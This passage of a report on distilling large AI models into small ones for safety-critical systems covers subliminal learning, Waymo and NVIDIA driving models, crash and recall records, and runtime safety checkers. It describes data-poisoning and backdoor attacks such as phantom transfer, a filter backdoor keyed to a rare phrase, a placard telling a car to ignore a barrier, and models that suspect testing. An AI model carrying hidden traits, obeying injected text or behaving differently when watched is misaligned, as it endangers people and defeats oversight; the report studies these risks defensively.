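Other defences act during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the student's predictions close to the original model's, mainly early in training. With number lists, the penalty cut the average rise in the trait's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. With maths solutions, it cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all their improvement in maths. But the method hardly helped Kitkana and Arora's digit network, which still recognised 49% of digits.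 Feng and colleagues found that restraining a student usually strengthens the transfer. They mostly penalised changes to the parameters rather than the predictions, and they looked for the settings that gave the most transfer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Planting a trait on purpose

An attacker can also tamper with the teacher, or with the training data before it reaches the student. Feng and colleagues describe an attack called phantom transfer, in which a biased teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at the bias. The bias still reaches students, even those built on a different model from the teacher. Later work found faint traces of the bias in the wording of the answers, which would explain why the attack doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting model.

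In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the poison more effective.

Since inspecting the data isn't enough, engineers also need to know where it came from. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data. For a distilled student, that means recording which version of the teacher generated each label, what the teacher was trained on, and who could change the files afterwards. A checksum can show whether the labels were altered after the teacher generated them, but not whether the teacher had a hidden trait.

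### Distillation that removes abilities

Distillation can also keep unwanted abilities from passing to the student. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn something dangerous, but existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. The model relearned Korean quickly. They also distilled the suppressed model into a student with random starting parameters, which acquired the English but learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

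In another test, the researchers trained two students to match a teacher model that had never learned Korean. One student started with random parameters, and the other already knew Korean. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher, but the student that had known Korean relearned it much faster because the ability had survived in its parameters.

This fits the theory of subliminal learning, since in both cases what the student learns from the teacher depends heavily on the student's starting point. Starting from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the suppressed model's parameters and repairing the damage by distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the removal was as hard to reverse as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% of the computation. But developers have to know which ability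 they want to remove, so they can't rely on the method to remove a trait nobody has noticed.

### How much room a narrow student has

A hidden trait, like a visible bias, remains if the teacher itself runs the system. The French-speaking teachers in Dubiński and colleagues' study responded to the trigger 95.5% of the time, about four times as often as their students. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason to distrust a student even when its training data look clean, but it is not by itself a reason to deploy the teacher instead.

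The studies above tested language models and digit networks. What they imply for other narrow students is inference.

A decision tree that reads ten measurements has almost no room for a hidden trait. The proof doesn't apply to it, because it shares no starting parameters with its teacher and the usual tree-learning methods don't train by small steps. Suppose it has 15 questions and 16 endings, for a total of 31 nodes, like VIPER's tree for simplified Pong. If each question compares one of ten measurements with one of 100 thresholds, and each ending gives one of five actions, the tree holds about 200 bits, as much as 25 letters of text. A trait could appear only as a wrong action for some range of measurements, and anyone who read the 15 questions could find that range. Someone who tampers with the labels could still plant a backdoor, which might need only a few extra questions. A reader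 would probably notice them among 31 nodes but not among the 9,757 in VIPER's tree for the running robot.

A trajectory network, which takes the positions of nearby road users and outputs a path for the car, has much more room for hidden traits. In the digit network, about 270,000 parameters and three copied outputs were enough to pass on a trait, but the student had the same design and starting parameters as its teacher. A smaller trajectory network can't share these with its teacher unless engineers build it from parts of the teacher. Kitkana and Arora note that developers often start students from the teacher's parameters because it improves distillation. For a safety-critical student, starting from new random parameters may be worth some loss of performance.

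Such a network can have driving habits, though it can't express a liking for owls. If the teacher gives cyclists too little room, engineers can measure this in the paths it produces. A habit would be hidden if the student picked it up from unrelated drives. To look for one, engineers could train a student only on the teacher's motorway drives, train a second student on another teacher's motorway drives, and test both at school crossings. If the first student drives more like the first teacher there than the second student does, it has picked up something that the training paths don't show.

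A small language model has the most room for hidden traits. Experiments have shown that language models can pick up preferences, backdoors and a tendency to cheat from a teacher, though mostly when the student and teacher were the same model. Choosing a student from a different model family should help. Training it on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities should also help, but the student would lose the extra information in soft labels. Restricting the student's output also limits what a hidden trait can do. A chatbot filter that can only name one of seven categories can't give harmful advice, but it could still let a dangerous prompt through whenever a certain phrase appears. If that phrase occurs in one prompt in ten million, a random sample of 6,361 prompts, the size of Cruz Filho and colleagues' test, has less than one chance in 1,500 of including it.

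## How driverless-car companies divide the work

Driverless cars are the largest real-world test of whether a large model can safely train a small one to work without it. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271 million miles without a human driver, and NVIDIA was offering large driving models for other companies to use as teachers for smaller ones. Both companies use small models in the car mainly for speed, and these models are still opaque neural networks.

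### Inside Waymo's car

Waymo's student has the same broad structure as its teacher, which Waymo describes as having three main parts. An encoder combines the readings from cameras, lidar and radar. A vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and plan the car's path.

The vision-language model is too slow to control the car and poor at judging space, so it only supplies hints. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes around it are clear, the encoder alone might treat the road as passable. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

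The parts exchange long lists of numbers that people can't interpret, but the system also produces a list of detected objects and a layout of the road, which people and other software can read. If a car passes too close to a cyclist, engineers can check the object list. They should look for the fault in perception if the cyclist is missing, and in prediction and planning if the cyclist is listed in the right place.

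The object list is still an incomplete record of the decision, because the decoder also receives the unreadable numbers and can react to something that isn't on the list. The readable outputs don't come from making the model smaller, since the teacher has them too.

### A checker that is also AI

A separate validation layer checks every path the student proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. In August 2026, Waymo described this layer as both "AI-based" and a "hard backstop". "Hard" refers to what happens when the layer finds a violation, not to how often it misses one.

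Engineers can prove that a simple rule like the stopping-distance certificate works, but for a learned checker they have to rely mostly on testing, and this takes as many cases as testing the driving model. A learned checker may, however, be able to make judgments that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a row of cones closes this lane or the next one. Waymo's description doesn't separate the learned checks from the fixed ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the layer could be formally verified.

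The layer may also miss what the student misses, because it seems to depend at least partly on what the student has perceived. Waymo says that the decoder that plans the path also produces signals for validating that path, and that the object list and road layout help make validation possible.

Suppose the student proposes 100 dangerous paths, 90 because it plans badly around objects it has detected and 10 because it has missed an object. A layer that catches 99% of the bad plans but relies on the student's object list lets about 11 dangerous paths through, including all 10 with a missed object. To stop those 10, the layer would need its own perception, such as a simple program that looks for obstacles in the raw lidar readings.

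### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a page about its Alpamayo driving models, describes them as teachers that run in data centres. Two of the models have 10 billion parameters, and the newest, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion. Each takes in the car's recent movement and video from several cameras, writes an explanation of what the car should do, and plots a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Alpamayo 2 Super can also name the planned manoeuvre, answer questions about the scene and label a company's own recordings. NVIDIA trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million written explanations.

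NVIDIA promotes the explanations as a way to make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". How far they do depends on how the explanation is connected to the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that a language model processes the images, the car's movement and the explanation as one sequence. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a path. It learns to do this from mixtures of noise $\epsilon$ and a recorded driving action $a$:

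$$z_t=(1-t)\,\epsilon+t\,a$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded action), and the expert learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the action. At every layer, the expert can use the language model's internal record of the whole sequence. That record includes the images, so the path can depend on something the explanation leaves out. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make explanations and paths agree, and reports a 37% improvement in consistency. The improvement alone doesn't show how often they still disagree.

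Developers can train a student to copy either the teacher's outputs, such as its paths, or the numbers inside the teacher's network. NVIDIA also suggests using the teacher to grade smaller models. Alpamayo 2 Super used more than 70 gigabytes of memory in a test with seven cameras. The car computer that NVIDIA recommends has 64 gigabytes, so the model would need shrinking even if speed didn't matter.

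NVIDIA gives these results for the teachers:

| Model | Parameters | Path error | Score when driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 Nano | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 Nano | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

The path error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of six that the model proposes. This can understate the error in actual driving, because a car has to choose one path without knowing which is closest. Most of the improvement was between two models of the same size. More than tripling the number of parameters reduced the path error by only half a centimetre, and the ranges for the two simulation scores overlap. A developer might therefore lose little performance by choosing the smaller teacher.

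NVIDIA promises "frontier-scale reasoning in the cloud and efficient, specialized models in the vehicle", but the part about the vehicle is still a marketing claim because the page gives no results for any distilled student. The company expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

Research on similar models suggests checking, when results appear, whether the explanations are still connected to the driving. *RT-VLA* (2026) describes a small driving model distilled from a larger one that both drives and writes explanations. The student can write explanations too, but to save time it uses a separate branch for them, which is disconnected from the driving branch while the car is moving. An investigator therefore couldn't treat such an explanation as the reason the car braked. Developers who distil Alpamayo will be tempted to do the same, because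 *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the model's reasoning as the main cause of delay.

The other is how the student behaves when it is in control. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) studies a compressed model for a robot arm. On recorded movements, the student's score for predicting the gripper was 99.6% of its teacher's, and it was just as good at predicting the direction of movement. It would have passed the tests engineers normally run before deployment, but its performance collapsed when it had to control the arm itself. Path error on recorded drives could be just as misleading for a distilled driving model.

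### Larger models in the car

Tesla, Wayve and XPeng are among the best-known companies that favour end-to-end driving, in which one network learns the whole task of turning sensor readings into driving. This approach is compatible with distillation, because the network can still learn from a larger teacher. But it raises the question of whether a company should put the largest model it can into the car and do without readable intermediate steps.

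There are good arguments for doing so. An object list contains only the kinds of object its designers thought of, which may not include a mattress sliding off a roof rack. A larger model may also handle rare cases better, because shrinking a model tends to weaken that ability.

Fairly large models can already run in a car. NVIDIA reports that the 10-billion-parameter model described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) drove on city streets with a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres. In simulation, the model had 35% fewer close encounters than a version that planned paths without written reasoning. If the reasoning only helps when it happens during the drive, a student model that skips it to save time will lose some of the benefit.

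Waymo accepts part of the argument. It prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, trains its system end to end, and wants the system to learn what matters from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". It objects to networks that go straight from pixels to steering, because people can't tell how they reach their decisions. This objection is to the lack of structure rather than to size, since a large end-to-end model could also produce a list of objects and have a checker review its output.

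### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

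The reduction in serious injuries is based on very few crashes, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the overall result. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicate reports and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

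Results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both can be right, but neither is enough on its own to show how safe the cars are there.

These figures can't show whether Waymo's design is safer than its rivals'. IIHS points out that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Mileage from cars with a supervising driver wouldn't be a substitute, because the driver prevents some crashes.

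### Closed lanes and repeated recalls

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively few miles and where California has now banned them. The problems there began in spring 2026 with the incidents that led to the June recall. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed the ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

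Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. It resumed freeway rides on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Nobody can tell whether the new software made such incidents rarer without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

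Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another event, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California restricted the company's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its cars because of the problem with closed lanes, which it still had not fixed by the end of November.

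Waymo reports that the autumn closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its injury rate even if the comparison had included freeways. A car can drive past construction workers many times before it hits one, so this kind of danger takes a long time to show up in a crash rate.

Waymo says its validation layer checks every path against traffic laws, and driving in a closed lane generally breaks those laws. If the layer works as described, it did not reject the paths in these incidents. The recall report doesn't mention the layer, so it doesn't explain why.

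Another fault may have survived a repair. In December 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that regulators are investigating whether the software update failed to fix this, because most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the update.

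Waymo has sometimes restricted where its cars go instead of relying on new software alone. After an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road in April 2026, the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such a restriction is easier to verify than a retrained network, because checking that a car stays off a fixed list of roads doesn't require listing every flood or lane closure it might fail to recognise.

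A second recall in November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic. Waymo presents hand signals as a good use for its vision-language model. Claims Journal reports that in the crash behind the recall, the car followed an officer's directions, but something then blocked its view of the officer. The problem may have been keeping track of the situation rather than interpreting the signal.

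A student model that was easier to audit might have helped with some of these faults. If the planner had been a short list of rules, engineers could have seen which hazards it ranked above a closed lane, but not whether the cameras and the networks that process their images would recognise the closure.

### How much is due to distillation

Waymo's record shows that a system with a distilled student can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but not how much distillation contributed. The cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps, a validation layer and remote staff who can advise them, and they drive only in areas Waymo has chosen. Waymo's figures combine many versions of the software, some of which may have had a different design.

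Engineers could separate these effects by running three networks through the same simulated drives: the teacher, the student, and a network of the student's size trained without a teacher. Waymo's posts on its AI don't report how the student compares with either of the other two.

Waymo could run a more specific test by replaying the recordings of the freeway incidents in closed lanes through the teacher, which wouldn't have to run in real time. If the teacher would also have driven between the cones, putting it in the car wouldn't have prevented those incidents. If it would have stopped, the student probably lost some of the teacher's ability in distillation.

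Waymo's system can be audited mainly because of its object list, road layout and validation layer, not because the student is small. If Waymo could fit the teacher into the car and kept those three parts, an investigator would have about as much to inspect as now. Without them, even the small student would be an opaque network. The student's small size does reduce the computing needed for simulated testing.

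## The case for deploying the large model itself

If a student is an opaque network, as Waymo's is, it isn't much easier to inspect than its teacher. If the teacher fits in the machine, deploying it may then be the better choice, because it will probably cope better with situations nobody planned for.

### Unfamiliar situations

Suppose a small driving model's training data contains no examples of a horse loose on a motorway. The model has to treat the horse as something it was trained on, perhaps a large dog or a parked van, and neither is a good guide to what a frightened horse will do. A large model trained on a vast range of text and video has learned a lot about horses, though perhaps not about horses on motorways, and can combine that with what it learned about traffic. It could have taught the small model to handle this case, but only if someone had thought to include a horse in the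 training data.

The best recent evidence that large models handle difficult cases well comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. The agents ask questions, order tests and revise the diagnosis as results come in. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

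All of these cases were simulated, and MAI-DxO only proposes diagnoses and doesn't treat anyone. The physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such hard cases. MAI-DxO also misdiagnosed about 52 of the 304 cases. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones.

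Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement in Microsoft's diagnostic system came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that put a much weaker model into the same system would therefore probably lose accuracy. But Microsoft compared general-purpose models, so its comparison is weak evidence about a student model distilled specifically for diagnosis. The advantage over physicians also varies between studies. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%.

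Specialised systems have sometimes beaten large models. DXplain, which computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital first developed in 1984, ranks possible diagnoses using thousands of disease profiles. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with popular chatbots, and Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI* reports that DXplain did better. The researchers work at the hospital that built DXplain, and the chatbots are now at least a year and a half old. DXplain shows that decades of specialised work can be worth more than general knowledge, though it isn't a distilled student.

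Very few studies have tested a student and its own teacher on the same unfamiliar cases. Cruz Filho and colleagues came close with their chatbot filters, one of which did about as well as its much larger teacher on prompts written to evade detection. But those prompts were disguised versions of familiar requests, which are an easier test than new kinds of requests. The pruning experiments on photo classifiers suggest that size can help in rare cases, since shrinking those networks disproportionately hurt performance on some uncommon groups. A large model's advantage in rare cases is therefore plausible, but an engineer would have to measure it for the specific task.

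### A simple controller in reserve

Nobody can prove that a large model will always act safely, but a runtime checker can make the whole system safe without such a proof. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

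*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have formally verified and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and they give it a time limit. If it finishes in time and a quick check finds the list in order, the system uses its answer. Otherwise the slow program does the sorting. The result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

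A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. The checker in a Simplex system therefore tests only whether the trusted controller could still recover the machine afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make recovery impossible and accept every other command.

This depends on the difference between states that are within the machine's safety limits and states that are recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller, starting from there, would keep the machine within those limits from then on. A machine can be within its limits now and already be unrecoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour.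 The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The stopping-distance certificate from earlier can serve as the basis of a switching rule. Suppose a large model drives a car at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle $x$ metres away, and the trusted controller can brake at $a$ metres per second squared. The checker examines the model's command every $\tau$ seconds. If the model proposes an acceleration $u$ (negative for braking), the checker allows it only if the car could still stop after following it until the next check:

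$$x\;\ge\; v\tau+\tfrac12u\tau^2+\frac{(v+u\tau)^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check, and the last is the stopping distance from its new speed. Take $v=20$, $a=5$ and $\tau=0.1$, with the obstacle 42.5 metres away:

| Model's proposal | Distance needed | Checker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 43.2 m | Block |
| Hold speed | 42.0 m | Allow |
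| Brake gently at 2 m/s² | 41.2 m | Allow |

If the model keeps the car at the same speed, the obstacle is 40.5 metres away a tenth of a second later, and the checker would then block all three proposals. If the model still doesn't brake hard enough, the trusted controller takes over, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops the car half a metre short of the obstacle, so the guarantee holds whatever the reason for the model's failure.

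Engineers can simplify the rule by ignoring the model's proposal and assuming the worst case. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step. If the car can never accelerate faster than 3 metres per second squared, the trusted controller takes over at 43.2 metres whatever the model proposes. This version is easier to verify, but the trusted controller takes over slightly sooner.

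The checker can also adjust a command instead of blocking it. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the proposed one. At 42.5 metres, such a filter would cut the proposed acceleration from 3 to about 1.2 metres per second squared, which just satisfies the rule.

Aviation has used these ideas for years. Sha explains that the Boeing 777's normal flight controller is complex and was new for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on 747 control laws that had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one could handle.

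The unverified controller can even be a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its automatic ground-collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Designers can build a checker for a large model without a theory of how the model makes decisions, just as this system's designers didn't need one for pilots.

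### Why the backup should be simple

An engineer might prefer to run several large models and take a majority vote. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, shows why a simple backup can be a better use of the same money. It assumes that a program of complexity $C$, on which engineers spend effort $E$, works without failure for time $t$ with probability

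$$R=e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $k$ is a constant. More complex programs fail sooner, more effort makes them last longer, and splitting a fixed budget leaves less effort for each version. Suppose one complex controller that receives the whole budget fails once in ten years on average. Dividing the budget equally in the other designs gives these chances of getting through a year:

| Design | Chance of no system failure in a year |
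|---|---|
| One complex controller | 90.5% |
| Three complex controllers and a majority vote | 83.3% |
| One complex controller and a backup a tenth as complex | 99.6% |

The formula is an assumption about software, not a measurement, and the calculation also assumes that failures are independent and the switch works perfectly. A large model's reliability may not depend on effort in this way. But the backup's advantage comes mainly from having much less to do, since it only has to keep the machine safe, not perform the whole task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this difference between the two controllers as fundamental to Simplex.

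### When a checker works

The machine needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. But stopping isn't always safe, since a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, and a limit on the dose would protect the patient just as well if a large model pressed the button. Other tasks, such as diagnosis, have no simple fallback, because no comparable limit can recognise a wrong answer. A doctor can review MAI-DxO's advice, but on the hard cases in Microsoft's study, doctors were right much less often than the system, so a doctor who overruled it might often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

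The checker also has to detect the danger in time. If fog limits its sensors to 30 metres, a car with the same brakes and the same time between checks can stop within that distance from at most about 61 kilometres an hour, down from the 72 in the example. A well-designed checker would therefore treat the limit of its sensor range as an obstacle and slow the car before anything appears.

Sensing is the easiest condition to overlook. A checker that relies on the main model's list of detected objects, as Waymo's validation layer may do, will miss whatever the model has missed. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A checker that looks for solid objects in raw lidar readings can detect pedestrians without having to classify them as pedestrians.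 It may miss a child standing behind a hedge, but so would the large model's cameras, and the only protection then is to drive slowly.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer and it crashes, neither can brake. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time. A large model can use up a computer's memory, so the safest arrangement is probably to run the checker and the backup on a separate computer.

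### How much freedom the large model keeps

A checker that intervenes too often wastes the large model's abilities. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers supervision functions, also known as safety cages, that keep an AI system within safe limits. It warns that simple limits on the output can make the system behave like the limiter itself, which removes the reason for using AI. For example, a fixed cap of 30 kilometres an hour would make many driving models safer, but they would all drive at about the same low speed.

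Simple limits can also be too weak. A steering angle that is harmless at walking pace can roll a car over at high speed, and a car doesn't stop the moment someone brakes. For machines with momentum, the technical report therefore recommends limits based on the machine's state, such as barrier certificates. ASTM's F3269, the aviation standard described earlier, likewise uses a monitor that tracks where the aircraft is heading.

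The size of the recoverable region depends on how much engineers can prove. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared but they can prove only 4, the model has to keep 52 metres from the obstacle instead of 42 to hold its speed. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, regain some of this lost freedom by calculating the safe region for current conditions while the machine runs, and by choosing among several trusted controllers. A car with such a system could keep a longer distance on ice than on a dry road. In their path-following tests, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a controller that had learned by imitation.

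For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to calculate the whole recoverable region in advance. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the checker can instead simulate the backup taking over from the current state and see whether the machine ends up somewhere safe. The further ahead the checker simulates, the more sensitive its prediction is to measurement errors.

Checking during operation can remove the need to verify the backup beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that their version of Simplex is safe even when the main and backup controllers are both opaque. In one case study, neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the groups of F-16s they flew still avoided collisions. So a distilled student could act as the backup for its own teacher without first being proven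 safe. The checker would still need a correct model of how the machine moves.

### A slow adviser and a fast controller

Engineers can deploy a large model alongside a small one. The large model can run slowly and give advice, while a small controller, which might be a distilled student, makes the urgent decisions. Waymo's car and the robot from Corsi and colleagues both use a large model to interpret the scene and a faster network to choose the movement.

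The delay determines what kind of advice is useful. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second comes within sight of a closed road 120 metres ahead, and its small controller doesn't recognise the closure.

| Adviser's response time | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 80 m | 2.5 m/s², fairly gentle |
| 3 seconds | 60 m | 3.3 m/s², firm |
| 4.5 seconds | 30 m | 6.7 m/s², more than this car can manage |

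With a response time of 4 seconds, the car can only just stop. A slower response is useless here unless the small controller slows the car while it waits. The situation must also be the same when the response arrives. A closed road will still be closed three seconds later, but a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second will have moved 15 metres. A large model that responds slowly is therefore better suited to advising on roadworks, floods and weather than to tracking people.

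The small controller must stay safe when advice is late, wrong or missing. Engineers can give each piece of advice an expiry time and allow the adviser only to add restrictions, such as a lower speed or an area to avoid. Bad advice then mostly causes delays. But sometimes the right advice is to relax a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree. A runtime checker should test such a manoeuvre against the fast sensors' latest readings, because the adviser's data on the oncoming lane may be several seconds old.

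### The case against the large model

Delay is a more serious problem when the large model controls the machine directly. NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter model is fast enough to drive on city streets, but the company's newest model is too large for the memory of the recommended car computer. Running the model in a data centre avoids this limit but depends on a connection that may fail in a tunnel. A checker can treat a late answer as a bad one, as Sha's timer does, and hand control to the backup, but if answers are often late, the backup will do much of the driving.

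Large language models often generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 1% of the time, a tester who asks once will miss it 99% of the time. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 repetitions without a dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that the rate for that one question is below 1%. Engineers can set the model to always produce its most likely output, but a slight change in the question's wording may still change the answer.

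A vendor may also replace the model. A hospital that uses it over the internet could test one version and end up using another, and its test results would no longer apply. A contract can fix the version for a time, and a hospital that runs its own copy controls when it changes. An update doesn't invalidate the safety proof for a checker, but it may raise the accident rate. Suppose the backup has to take over from the model once in 10,000 hours and fails one time in 1,000 when it does. The system then has an accident about once in 10 million hours. If an update makes takeovers ten times as common, accidents become ten times as common too. Hobbs and colleagues make the related point that designers still need some confidence in the main controller even when there is a checker.

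Neural networks also make mistakes with high confidence. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often do this, both on unfamiliar inputs and after tiny changes to familiar ones. A checker that steps in only when the model's confidence is low will miss these errors, while one based on stopping distance doesn't use confidence. TR 5469 also suggests training a simpler student network on the main model's outputs and using it, with labelled data, to estimate how far to trust those outputs. Engineers would have to make sure that the student hadn't learned to make the same mistakes as the main model.

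Small networks share that weakness, and attackers can manipulate their inputs too. But attackers can also use text to manipulate a large model that follows written instructions. Someone could hold up a placard telling the car to ignore the barrier ahead, and a model that reads text in camera images might obey. A small network that takes only positions and speeds as input can't read the placard, though an attacker could still fool the sensors that measure those positions.

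The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that large models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. A stopping-distance checker doesn't depend on that evidence, because it blocks a dangerous command however the model behaved in tests. No such checker exists for a system that gives diagnoses, so its operator has little besides test results to rely on.

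## How safety standards and certifiers treat each design

Whichever design engineers choose, they usually have to convince an outside reviewer that it is safe enough. The reviewer may be an aviation authority, a medical regulator or an assessor who applies an industrial standard, and most work from rules that predate modern AI. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, calls for engineers to state what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. But a trained network has no particular line of code that makes a car stop for pedestrians.

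ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, is the closest thing to a guide for the four designs. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it. The report classifies AI by where engineers use it and by how well existing methods can deal with it.

### Usage levels and technology classes

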